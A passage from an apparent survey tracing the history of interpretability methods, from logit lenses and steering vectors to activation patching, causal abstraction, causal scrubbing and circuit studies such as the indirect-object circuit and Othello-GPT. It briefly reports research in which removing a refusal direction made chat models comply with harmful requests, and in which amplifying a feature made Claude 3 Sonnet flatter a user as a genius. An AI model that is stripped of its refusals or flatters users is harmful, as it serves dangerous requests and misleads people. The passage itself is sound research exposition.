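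In a second paper, published in 2022, they used this to reduce the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half. They picked ten value vectors that favoured harmless words and kept them switched on.

The two lines of work therefore overlap. Both multiply intermediate activations by $W_U$, and the forum post did so first. The idea that feed-forward layers act as memories came from the NLP researchers, and nothing in the post anticipated it. The lens also later became more like probing. Its raw readouts were poor in some models, so Nora Belrose and colleagues (2023) trained a small correction for each layer and called the result the tuned lens. The correction is in effect a linear probe that predicts the model's own final output.

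### Steering with vectors

Adding and subtracting vectors has been popular in NLP since 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that the word2vec vector for *king*, minus *man*, plus *woman*, lies close to *queen*. Tal Linzen pointed out in 2016 that the usual test of such analogies excludes the three input words from the possible answers, and that without this rule the nearest word is often one of those three.

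Saphra and Wiegreffe see a clear influence of this arithmetic on later steering methods. But the two results are different, because the arithmetic only compares entries in a table, whereas steering changes what a running model writes.

A much closer precedent comes from Nishant Subramani and colleagues, who introduced the term "steering vectors" at an ACL conference in 2022. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed and searched for a vector $z$ that, when added to the activations in one layer, would make the model produce a chosen sentence $w_1,\dots,w_T$:

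$$\max_z\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p\big(w_t\mid w_{<t},\,z\big)$$

The best vectors reproduced sentences almost perfectly, with BLEU scores above 99 out of 100. The researchers then averaged the vectors for positive restaurant and business reviews, subtracted the average for negative ones, and used the difference to change the sentiment of other sentences.

Alexander Turner and colleagues came to steering from AI safety research. Earlier in 2023, they had changed where a maze-solving network went by subtracting a vector from its activations. In May they described a similar experiment with GPT-2 on LessWrong, and a paper followed in August. Their method, activation addition, needs only two prompts. For example, they ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", took the difference between the activations at one layer, and added a multiple of it while the model continued another text:

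$$x^{(\ell)}\leftarrow x^{(\ell)}+c\,\big(x^{(\ell)}_{\text{Love}}-x^{(\ell)}_{\text{Hate}}\big)$$

With this addition, the model could continue the prompt "I hate you because" with affectionate text. Subramani and colleagues had to run an optimisation for each sentence, while Turner and colleagues needed two extra runs of the model and no training.

The two methods overlap. Both add a vector to the activations of GPT-2 without changing its weights, and both can obtain that vector by subtracting an example of a quality from an example of its opposite. Activation addition reduced the computation enough for researchers to try this on larger models and on behaviour that matters for safety. Later in 2023, Nina Rimsky and colleagues steered Llama 2, a chat model, by averaging the differences over many pairs of prompts, which brought the method closer to Subramani and colleagues' averages. In 2024,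 Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction associated with refusal in each of 13 chat models. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Sparse autoencoders also provide vectors to add. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for sycophantic praise in Claude 3 Sonnet and set it to five times its highest observed value. When told that the user had invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", the model normally replied that the saying was old and well known, but with the feature turned up it called the user an unmatched genius.

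## Where did activation patching come from?

Researchers change a model's activations to find out how it works, as well as to steer it. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes. If it does, the activation carries information that differs between the two inputs. Unlike a successful probe, this result also shows that the model uses the information.

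The name "activation patching" became common in mechanistic interpretability from 2022, but NLP researchers had already published the technique twice in 2020, under two other names and for two different purposes.

### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a drug treats a disease but also gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin affects the disease as well. The drug then affects the disease both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin, which statisticians call a mediator. Judea Pearl used this example in 2001 and defined both effects. The indirect effect is the change in a patient who doesn't take the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

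The effect of an intervention is much easier to study in a neural network than in a patient. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug, but a researcher can run a network on the same sentence as often as necessary and set any activation to any value.

Mario Giulianelli and colleagues presented an early intervention on a language model's activations at the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018. They trained probes on the internal states of a recurrent model that had to make verbs agree with their subjects. They then used the probes' gradients to adjust those states while the model was reading, and the model got more verbs right. Activation patching also changes activations, but it takes the new values from another run of the model instead of computing them with a probe.

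### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied Pearl's definitions to language models, with neurons and attention heads in the role of the aspirin. They studied gender bias, which they measured for a prompt $u$ as

$$y(u)=\frac{p(\text{anti-stereotypical word}\mid u)}{p(\text{stereotypical word}\mid u)}$$

After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave *he* a probability of 3.1% and *she* 22.4%, so $y$ was about 0.14. An unbiased model would score 1. When the researchers changed *nurse* to *man*, the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, and $y$ rose to about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

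$$\mathrm{TE}=\frac{y_{\text{man}}(u)}{y_{\text{nurse}}(u)}-1=\frac{13.1}{0.14}-1\approx 92.6$$

To find out how much of this passes through a mediator $z$, such as one neuron, they ran the model in two mixed conditions and averaged over many prompts:

$$\mathrm{NDE}=\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{y_{\text{man},\,z_{\text{nurse}}}(u)}{y_{\text{nurse}}(u)}-1\right],\qquad \mathrm{NIE}=\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{y_{\text{nurse},\,z_{\text{man}}}(u)}{y_{\text{nurse}}(u)}-1\right]$$

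For the natural direct effect (NDE), the prompt contains *man* but the neuron keeps its value from *nurse*. For the natural indirect effect (NIE), the prompt contains *nurse* but the neuron has its value from *man*, which is activation patching. If patching one neuron raised $y$ from 0.14 to 0.28 (made-up numbers), the neuron's indirect effect on that prompt would be 1.

The researchers used 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. The average total effect in GPT-2 small was about 112, compared with 0.12 when the model had random weights. Patching the most influential 4% of neurons had as much effect as patching all of them, and more than half of those neurons were in the word embeddings and the first layer. Part of this result was inevitable, because replacing every number in the embedding of *nurse* with those for *man* is the same as changing the word, so patching the embeddings alone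 produces the full effect.

The neurons also reinforced one another. In GPT-2 small, the indirect effects of patching each neuron separately added up to only 4.0, so patching single neurons would have missed most of the effect.

To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used longer prompts, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The model could continue with "was caring", which suggests that *she* is the nurse, or "was screaming", which suggests the farmer. They changed *she* to *he* and patched the heads' attention weights. Ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads together matched the effect of patching all 144, and the first six they selected were in layers 4 and 5. Vig had already linked one of the most influential heads to pronouns in 2019 by looking at its attention patterns.

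Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so some of their contributions cancelled out. The total effect on these prompts was small, at 0.25. Still, the experiment answers one objection from the attention debate, because it tests whether attention weights affect the output instead of assuming that they do. The results for BERT were less clear. In its larger version, the effect seemed concentrated in a few heads under one way of scoring the continuations and spread out under another.

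### Testing BERT against an algorithm

Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a component. Geiger, Richardson and Potts wanted to know what the component represents and whether the model uses it the way a particular algorithm would (*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, 2020).

Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. If some children are not holding plants, it follows that they are not holding flowers. Without *not*, the inference fails, because they might be holding some other plant. A short algorithm, which the researchers called INFER, solves every example in their dataset:

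1. Find out which of the two differing words is more general, and store the answer in a variable called *lexrel*.
2. If the sentences contain *not*, reverse the value.
3. Return the result as the answer.

A version of BERT trained on ordinary inference examples got only 2.2% of the negated sentences right. After further training on negated sentences with different word pairs, it got 90.0% right. This suggested that BERT had learned something like INFER, but correct answers alone couldn't show how the model reached them.

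If BERT follows INFER, it must store *lexrel* somewhere. The researchers considered 36 locations, one per layer for each of three tokens: the two differing words and a special token at the start. Linear probes could read *lexrel* well at 34 of them, so probing did little to narrow the search.

They therefore introduced the interchange intervention. Let $L$ be a location, and $i$ and $j$ two examples. While BERT processes $i$, the researcher replaces its vector at $L$ with the one BERT computed there for $j$. The researcher makes the matching change in INFER by giving *lexrel* the value it has for $j$. If BERT stores *lexrel* at $L$ and uses it, both should give the same answer:

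$$\mathrm{INFER}_{\text{lexrel}(i)\rightarrow \text{lexrel}(j)}(i)=\mathrm{BERT}_{L(i)\rightarrow L(j)}(i)$$

In the example about plants and flowers, the second sentence follows from the first. If the researcher copies in the vector from a sentence pair in which *pugs* becomes *dogs*, INFER's output would change to "doesn't follow", because that pair goes from a narrower word to a broader one. BERT's output should change in the same way. If the vector comes from a pair in which *trees* becomes *elms*, the output should stay the same.

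Testing every pair of examples at all 36 locations would have taken almost 300 million swaps, so Geiger and colleagues first tried a random sample and chose the most promising location, in layer 3 above the differing word of the second sentence. They then tested every pair of the 2,678 examples at that location, which took about 7 million swaps.

The equation didn't hold for the whole dataset, so they searched for subsets in which it held for every pair. They required each subset to include swaps that changed the answer. Without this requirement, a location that BERT ignored would have passed the test on any group of examples with the same value of *lexrel*. They found four separate subsets, of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If the swaps had randomised BERT's answers, the expected number of subsets larger than 20 would have been below $10^{-8}$.

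Chance is therefore not a serious explanation, but the word "partially" in the paper's title is justified. The four subsets cover only 9% of the dataset, and the researchers found them by searching the results rather than predicting which examples would work. The largest subset involved only 13 of the dataset's 69 narrower words, so BERT may have learned the rule only for certain kinds of things.

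Geiger and colleagues gave several reasons why BERT might follow INFER more widely than they could show. They had tested only one location fully, and BERT might store *lexrel* in different places for different inputs. Swapping whole vectors might be too crude, and their search for subsets was not exhaustive. They also said the method did not yet have a formal basis.

### Causal abstraction

Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern provided the formal basis in 2019 with a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied this theory to neural networks. In the paper's method, a researcher writes down an algorithm, matches each of its variables to a location in the network, and tests the match with interchange interventions.

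They explained it with a network that adds three numbers, $x+y+z$. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $x+y$ at location $L_1$, keeps $z$ at location $L_2$, and then adds the two. For the input (1, 2, 3) the answer is 6. If a researcher replaces the activation at $L_1$ with the one from the input (4, 5, 6), the algorithm gives $4+5+3=12$, and the network should also output 12 if the hypothesis is right. If the outputs match for every pair of inputs, at both $L_1$ and $L_2$, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

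Passing the test means $L_1$ functions as the sum. It doesn't show how $L_1$ encodes that information, since a network that stored 4 and 5 there separately and added them later would also pass.

Geiger and colleagues then tested BERT and a recurrent network on harder inference problems, with sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". BERT got 88% right and the recurrent network 46%. For each variable and location, they swapped activations between all pairs of 1,000 examples. They found sizeable subsets that matched the algorithm for almost every variable in BERT, but much smaller ones in the recurrent network. Using probes, they again found the relevant information at nearly every location they tested, whereas the swaps singled out a few.

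A researcher still had to guess where each variable might be. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, this was a clear limitation, because testing the wrong locations could mean missing a structure that was really there. The Stanford researchers responded in two ways. One was interchange intervention training, which trains a network to respond to swaps as the algorithm would. The other, in 2023, was distributed alignment search, which looks for the variable in a finished network and allows it to occupy any set of directions in a vector. If $R$ is a rotation and $P$ keeps only the first few coordinates, the swap becomes

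$$h_{\text{base}}\leftarrow R^{\top}\big[(I-P)\,R\,h_{\text{base}}+P\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

The method learns the rotation that makes the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's. It can therefore find a variable that no single neuron represents, and one would expect such variables if networks use superposition.

### Causal tracing in ROME

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used patching to find where GPT models store facts, as part of their work on ROME. Yonatan Belinkov was a co-author, as he had been of Vig and colleagues' study. The ROME researchers called their procedure causal tracing. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", it works as follows:

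1. Run the model normally and save every activation. The model predicts *Seattle*.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability of *Seattle* falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation $h$ to its saved value. See how far the probability recovers.

The indirect effect of $h$ is

$$\mathrm{IE}(h)=P_{\text{noisy, }h\text{ restored}}(\textit{Seattle})-P_{\text{noisy}}(\textit{Seattle})$$

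This is the same quantity that Vig and colleagues measured, except that it is a difference in probability instead of a proportional change, and a noisy run replaces the second sentence. Using noise means that nobody has to write a matching sentence for each fact. But noise can push the model into states that never occur in normal use, and the same amount of noise may have no effect where activations are large. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made both criticisms later in 2022 when it introduced its own method.

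### Patching a single path

Patching a component changes the input of every later component that receives its output. A researcher may want to test only one of these connections. In the induction circuit, for example, the claim is that the induction head uses the output of the previous-token head, but patching the previous-token head could change the prediction through a different connection.

Path patching isolates the connection between two components, a sender and a receiver. The researcher runs the model on the original input, gives the sender its activation from another input, and holds the components in between at their original values. This produces the value the receiver would have computed if the sender alone had changed. The researcher then runs the model on the original input again, sets the receiver to that value, and lets everything after it run normally.

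In a transformer, the direct connection is simple to write down, because every component adds its output to the residual stream. If $o_S$ is the sender's output, the receiver's input $x_R$ changes to

$$x_R\leftarrow x_R-o_S(\text{original})+o_S(\text{other})$$

while all other components still receive the original stream. If this alone prevents the model from continuing "A B A B A" with B, the induction head must be using what the previous-token head supplied.

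Kevin Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace how GPT-2 small identifies an indirect object, and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed it further in 2023. Path patching had a clear precedent in "path-specific effects", which statisticians had studied since at least 2005. Vig and colleagues had recommended studying these effects in language models as a promising next step, but had not tried it.

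### Causal scrubbing

By late 2022, researchers had proposed several circuits but had no standard way to check them. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* offered a single score for a whole explanation. As in causal abstraction, the researcher must state a hypothesis as a simple algorithm and match the algorithm's steps to parts of the network. The two methods differ in which swaps the researcher makes. The addition network, with (1, 2, 3) as the original input, illustrates the difference.

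| Step | Causal abstraction | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an input to copy from | Any input, such as (4, 5, 6) | For $L_1$, one with the same $x+y$, such as (0, 3, 8). For $L_2$, one with the same $z$, such as (7, 7, 3) |
| Change the network | Replace the activation at $L_1$ | Replace both activations, and also replace whatever the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with values from random inputs |
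| Change the algorithm | Set $S_1$ to 9 | No change |
| Expected answer | 12 | Still 6 |
| Score | Share of swaps for which network and algorithm agree | Average performance after the swaps, compared with normal performance |

Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output and repeats the replacement at every step. The hypothesis implies that $z$ has no influence on $L_1$, so the researcher can take the part of $L_1$ computed from $z$ from yet another input. The activation from (0, 3, 8) is then also a mixture.

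Causal scrubbing can test many claims in a single run, whereas early interchange interventions changed one variable at a time. But it is lenient in another way, because it tests only cases where the answer should stay the same. Suppose someone proposes that every component matters and carries all the information in the input. The only permitted swaps are then between identical inputs, so nothing changes and the explanation gets a perfect score. Causal abstraction would normally reject this explanation, because it also requires the proposed algorithm to predict correctly how the answer changes. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) showed that each method accepts some explanations that another rejects.

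Redwood first tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. The score was

$$\text{performance recovered}=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{scrubbed}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{normal}}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when the correct answers are in random order. Two partial versions of the researchers' explanation scored 88% and 84%. The full version, which combined activations from up to 51 inputs in one run, scored 72%. A more detailed explanation permits more swaps, so it has more chances to be wrong.

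They also tested the standard account of induction heads on a two-layer model without feed-forward networks, using ordinary web text. The account recovered only 35% of the model's performance. This rose to 86% after they revised the account in several ways, such as letting the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one. The standard account of how induction heads continue "A B A B A" therefore describes a real mechanism, but these heads do considerably more on natural text.

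Redwood listed several weaknesses of the method. It can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and an explanation can pass even if it leaves out something important. For example, some components may suppress a rule of thumb that the model would otherwise overuse. Leaving those components out of the explanation can improve its score on examples where the rule works.

Few researchers took up causal scrubbing. In a later comment on the post, Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, suggested that the method was annoying to implement and made people's explanations look bad. Shlegeris also wrote that the method's negative results had led the team to give up interpretability research within months. Another commenter replied that researchers had used the method successfully on very small models.

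### One operation under several names

| Name | What the researcher replaces | Where the new value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect, in causal mediation analysis | Neurons or attention weights | A run on an edited sentence |
| Interchange intervention | The vector at one location | A run on another example |
| Distributed interchange intervention | Some directions within a vector | A run on another example |
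| Causal tracing | An activation in a noisy run | The normal run |
| Activation patching | Any activation | Usually another run, but some researchers include zeros or averages |
| Path patching | What one component receives from another | A run on another input |
| Resampling ablation, in causal scrubbing | Any activation | A random input, from those the hypothesis allows |

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that interchange interventions can express most of these methods, and proposes using "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms. This is reasonable for the basic swap, but the methods still differ in what researchers conclude from it. A large indirect effect shows that a component matters, but not what it represents.

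Activation patching predates ROME, the paper Neel Nanda's 2022 guide credited for it. Both Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had copied activations between runs in 2020. ROME took its method from the mediation analysis of Vig and colleagues, and the connection is clear because Belinkov worked on both projects. ROME added the noisy run and applied the method to facts.

In its main post on causal scrubbing, Redwood compares the method with ROME's causal tracing and says that Wang and colleagues' work strongly inspired it, but doesn't mention either of the 2020 papers. Jenner and colleagues, one of whom had helped to develop causal scrubbing, wrote that it and causal abstraction arose "mostly independently". The differences between the two procedures support this. Redwood knew the swap itself from ROME, but probably developed the recursive test built on it independently.

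The older names also survived. *What Changed?* (Jeoung and Diesner, 2022) used Vig and colleagues' formulas to study how attempts to reduce gender bias affect a model's components, and still called the method causal mediation analysis. The Stanford researchers kept "interchange intervention" but changed how they described their field. They titled an early version of their theoretical paper *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023) and later changed the title to *Causal Abstraction: A Theoretical Foundation for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

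## Is knowing what a network encodes the same as knowing how it computes?

Suppose a probe shows that a network's activations contain the number of a sentence's subject, singular or plural. The network may still ignore that information when it picks the verb. Even if it doesn't, it could have found the subject in several ways, such as by following the grammar or by taking the first noun. Researchers can therefore ask three separate questions about a property:

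- **Does the network encode it?** A probe can answer this.
- **Does the network use it?** Interventions such as activation patching can answer this.
- **What algorithm does the network follow?** The answer is a series of steps from input to output, with evidence that the network carries them out.

### Marr's levels of analysis

Cognitive scientists often sort such questions by the levels of description that Marr and Poggio proposed. Marr's 1982 version has three levels, and one of his examples was a cash register, as Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recount in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*.

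An analysis at the computational level identifies the problem a system solves. A cash register does arithmetic, which fits shoppers' expectation that the total shouldn't depend on the order in which the cashier enters the items, among others. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents numbers and what steps it takes, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. The implementation level covers the physical parts, which could be gears or a chip. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that these are levels of analysis and have nothing to do with the size of the parts. One can describe a single attention head at all three levels.

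*Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) applies the scheme to language. If language exists to express structured thoughts, as Noam Chomsky argued, then one hypothesis at the algorithmic level is that a language processor parses sentences into syntax trees. Much of the probing work on BERT looked for representations of such trees.

Researchers disagree about which level of analysis interpretability belongs to. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, put all three questions about a property at the algorithmic level, because that level covers both representations and the steps that operate on them. Ku and colleagues put circuits, activation patching and sparse autoencoders at the implementation level, alongside brain imaging. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because a circuit study usually makes claims at both levels. For example, it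 might describe an algorithm, "find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed it", and identify the two heads that implement it.

### Information that a network doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks trained to judge if one sentence follows from another encode properties that are useless for that task. They kept only the sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 in all. Since tense never varied, it couldn't help a network choose an answer. They trained some recurrent networks on these pairs and others on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, then probed both groups for tense.

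The probes were almost equally accurate in both cases. For one design, accuracy was 82.8% when tense was useless and 82.9% when it was available, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the information about tense came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance.

The past-tense set probably included some other tenses, because its automatic labels matched those of the probing dataset only 89% of the time. An artificial task avoids this problem. The networks had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a *c* into half of the strings at random. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. When the networks' vectors were made smaller, the networks did the task equally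 well but the probe did worse, which suggests that the irrelevant information had occupied spare capacity.

A successful probe is therefore poor evidence that a network uses a property. Ravichander and colleagues thought a failed probe could be more informative.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, asked what BERT does when it loses a property. They removed the property as follows:

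1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from BERT's final vectors.
2. Delete the directions that the probe relies on. If $W$ is the probe's matrix, replace each vector $h$ with $Ph$, where $P$ is a projection chosen so that $WPh=0$.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and delete its directions too. Stop when a new probe does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
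4. Pass the altered vectors to BERT's output layer and see how many words it still predicts correctly.

Deleting directions can harm BERT's predictions whatever those directions represent, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives results for hidden words, which BERT was trained to predict. Before any deletion, BERT got 57.0% of these words right on the data for parts of speech and 57.7% on the data for the other properties.

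| Property | Most common label (%) | Probe (%) | Words right without the property (%) | Words right without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 78.3 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 84.4 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 86.1 | 90.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.5 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.2 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

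The probe for the start of a phrase beat guessing by 26 points, yet removing that information lowered BERT's accuracy by less than one point. Removing information about names lowered accuracy by 9 points, even though the probe for names beat guessing by only 5. The researchers also tried to remove labels for grammatical relations, but for hidden words this took 820 deletions from vectors of only 768 numbers, which left nothing in them. Random deletion did exactly the same damage, so that result can't show whether BERT uses grammatical relations.

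Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags reduced BERT's accuracy most on short function words. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners such as *the*, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT's predictions changed from *and*, *of* and *a* to *rotate*, *say* and *final*. BERT seems to use part of speech to predict that a function word belongs in the gap.

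A property may also matter most in layers other than those where a probe reads it best. For hidden words, deleting part-of-speech information did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read it accurately only towards the last layers.

The method has two main weaknesses. It removes only what a linear probe can find, so BERT might still encode phrase boundaries in another form, or might have finished using them in earlier layers. It can also remove information that merely correlates with the property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back and trained the output layer to use them. For the 12 tags, this more than restored BERT's accuracy, which is good evidence that the loss came from missing part-of-speech information. The experiment does not show how BERT works out a word's part of speech, or what steps it takes from there to a prediction.

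### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for such steps in GPT-2 small. Their example was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with *Mary*, the indirect object. They generated 100,000 sentences like this from 15 templates, and GPT-2 ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of them. A simple algorithm would be enough:

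1. Find all the names.
2. Discard any name that occurs twice.
3. Output the one that remains.

They started from the output and worked backwards with path patching, using activations from sentences with three unrelated names. They first found the heads that directly affect the prediction, then the heads those depend on, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, divided into seven groups.

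| Group | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first *John* to the token after it |
| Induction heads | At the second *John*, use that information to indicate where the first one was |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second *John*, attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | Bring the signal to the end of the text and turn the name movers away from *John*, the subject (S) |
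| Name-mover heads | Attend to *Mary* and raise its score |
| Negative name-mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover heads | Take over if the name movers are missing |

The induction heads were a surprise because in this task the model uses their output as a pointer to a position rather than as a copied token. Someone who knew only the standard account of these heads would have misjudged their role.

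To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on the three-name sentences. They then measured the average gap between the scores of the right and wrong names. The gap was 3.56 for the whole model and 0.46 smaller for the circuit, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. They called this test faithfulness.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out parts that do the same work. When the researchers removed all three name movers, for example, the gap shrank by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They therefore also tested completeness, which requires circuit and model to respond alike when the same heads $K$ are missing from both:

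$$\big|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\big|\approx 0\quad\text{for every } K\subseteq C$$

This held for random sets of heads and for whole groups. But when the researchers searched for the worst case, they found sets with a difference as large as 3.09. The circuit evidently leaves out something the model can fall back on. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the model's score, closer than the full circuit did, so faithfulness alone is a poor way to judge which circuit is the better explanation. The researchers also left the feed-forward networks intact throughout, and the model couldn't do the task at all without those after the first layer.

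The account did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, then repeating *Mary* as well should cause more errors. The researchers inserted "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, and the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of *John* instead, it was 0.4%. They conceded that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

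### Modular addition

The most complete answers come from much simpler networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, so the answer is 13. The network first memorised its training examples and only much later learned to add pairs it hadn't seen.

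The researchers worked out from the weights that it treats numbers as rotations. It represents $a$ and $b$ by the sines and cosines of the angles $w_ka$ and $w_kb$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$, and combines them with the school formula

$$\cos\big(w_k(a+b)\big)=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

together with the matching one for sines. It then scores each possible answer $c$ by adding up $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ for five values of $k$. If $c$ is 13, then $a+b-c$ is 113, every angle is a whole number of turns, and all five cosines are 1. With equal weights, the total is 5. For the wrong answer 14, the total is about −2.

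Replacing the network's scores with a weighted sum of these five terms made its predictions slightly better. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others did not hurt it. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for the indirect-object circuit, but the problem is far easier.

Even here, a researcher who knew only the encoding wouldn't know which algorithm the network had learned. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes work by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, who found that transformers trained on this task arrange the numbers in circles and then apply one of two algorithms, called Clock and Pizza.

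### Othello-GPT

Research on Othello-GPT applied methods from both traditions to one model. Othello is a board game in which players place black and white discs and turn over any opposing discs that they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it only the names of the squares, such as E3, without rules or a board. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. After training without any games that began with one of the four possible openings, it made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time in the test games, so it hadn't simply memorised sequences.

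The researchers then used probes to look for the board in the network, classifying each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the network's best layer. These probes were wrong about 26% of the time on the untrained network, so they weren't computing the board by themselves.

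To see whether the model used the board, they changed its activations until the probe reported a different one. If $p(x)$ is the probe's output and $B'$ the altered board, they repeatedly applied

$$x\leftarrow x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial\,\mathcal{L}(p(x),B')}{\partial x}$$

which moves the activation $x$ in small steps towards the new board. They then compared the model's predicted moves with those that would be legal on $B'$. There were 0.12 mistakes per position on average, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. It worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce.

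In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. They relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, and the accuracy of linear probes rose from 75.0% to 99.6%. Because the players take turns, a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. To recover its colour, a probe has to combine "mine or yours" with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do.

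With the new labels, the researchers could edit the network's representation of the board by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, which worked as well as the repeated adjustments. They could also trace part of the computation. Heads in the first layer pass on which squares players have used, and the direction for "empty" is close to the opposite of that signal. Some heads attend only to one player's moves.

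They presented the work at BlackboxNLP. They used the NLP tradition's main tool and gave a convincing answer about whether the model uses what it encodes, but explained only part of the algorithm. In the second half of a game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so it probably also had simpler methods for finding them. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the tests to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral. All of them learned the layout of the board, and their learned features were very similar.

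### Whole languages and narrow tasks

Linguists have good reason to study what a model encodes and uses, even without finding its algorithm, because they want to know what it has learned across all of a language's verbs and constructions. Elazar and colleagues could test part of speech on many kinds of ordinary text, whereas the indirect-object circuit covers sentences from 15 templates in which one person gives something to another. Wang and colleagues described such results as "highly detailed (though narrow) examples". Probes are also useful when people build other systems on a model's vectors. Ravichander and colleagues point out that these people need to know which information is available, not whether the original model used it.

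The case for circuits is that they help researchers predict what a model will do when something changes. A probe for names would have given no reason to expect that mentioning Mary twice would mislead GPT-2. But researchers can also make such predictions without circuits. Ku and colleagues describe how Tom McCoy and others predicted from the training objective alone that language models should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, and 17% of the time when it was 29.

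Some recent work uses causal methods to study questions from linguistics. In 2025, Sasha Boguraev, Christopher Potts and Kyle Mahowald studied English sentences in which a word appears far from its usual grammatical position, as in "What did she buy?", where *what* is the object of *buy*. Questions, relative clauses and several other constructions work like this, and linguists largely agree that they have a common structure. Using distributed interchange interventions, the researchers found that language models process these constructions in similar ways, with differences that depend partly on how frequent each construction is. The same year, Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on two multilingual models and found features for number, gender and tense that many languages share. By intervening on these features, they confirmed that the models use them.

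*Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) surveys probing, neurons, circuits and causal interventions together, as ways to find out whether models learn linguistic abstractions or rely on surface patterns. Narrow tasks also remain popular because they are easier to check. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to the indirect-object sentences to look for sparse features connected with GPT-2's mistakes, partly because researchers already knew much about the circuit.

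## Why did research move from BERT to decoder-only models?

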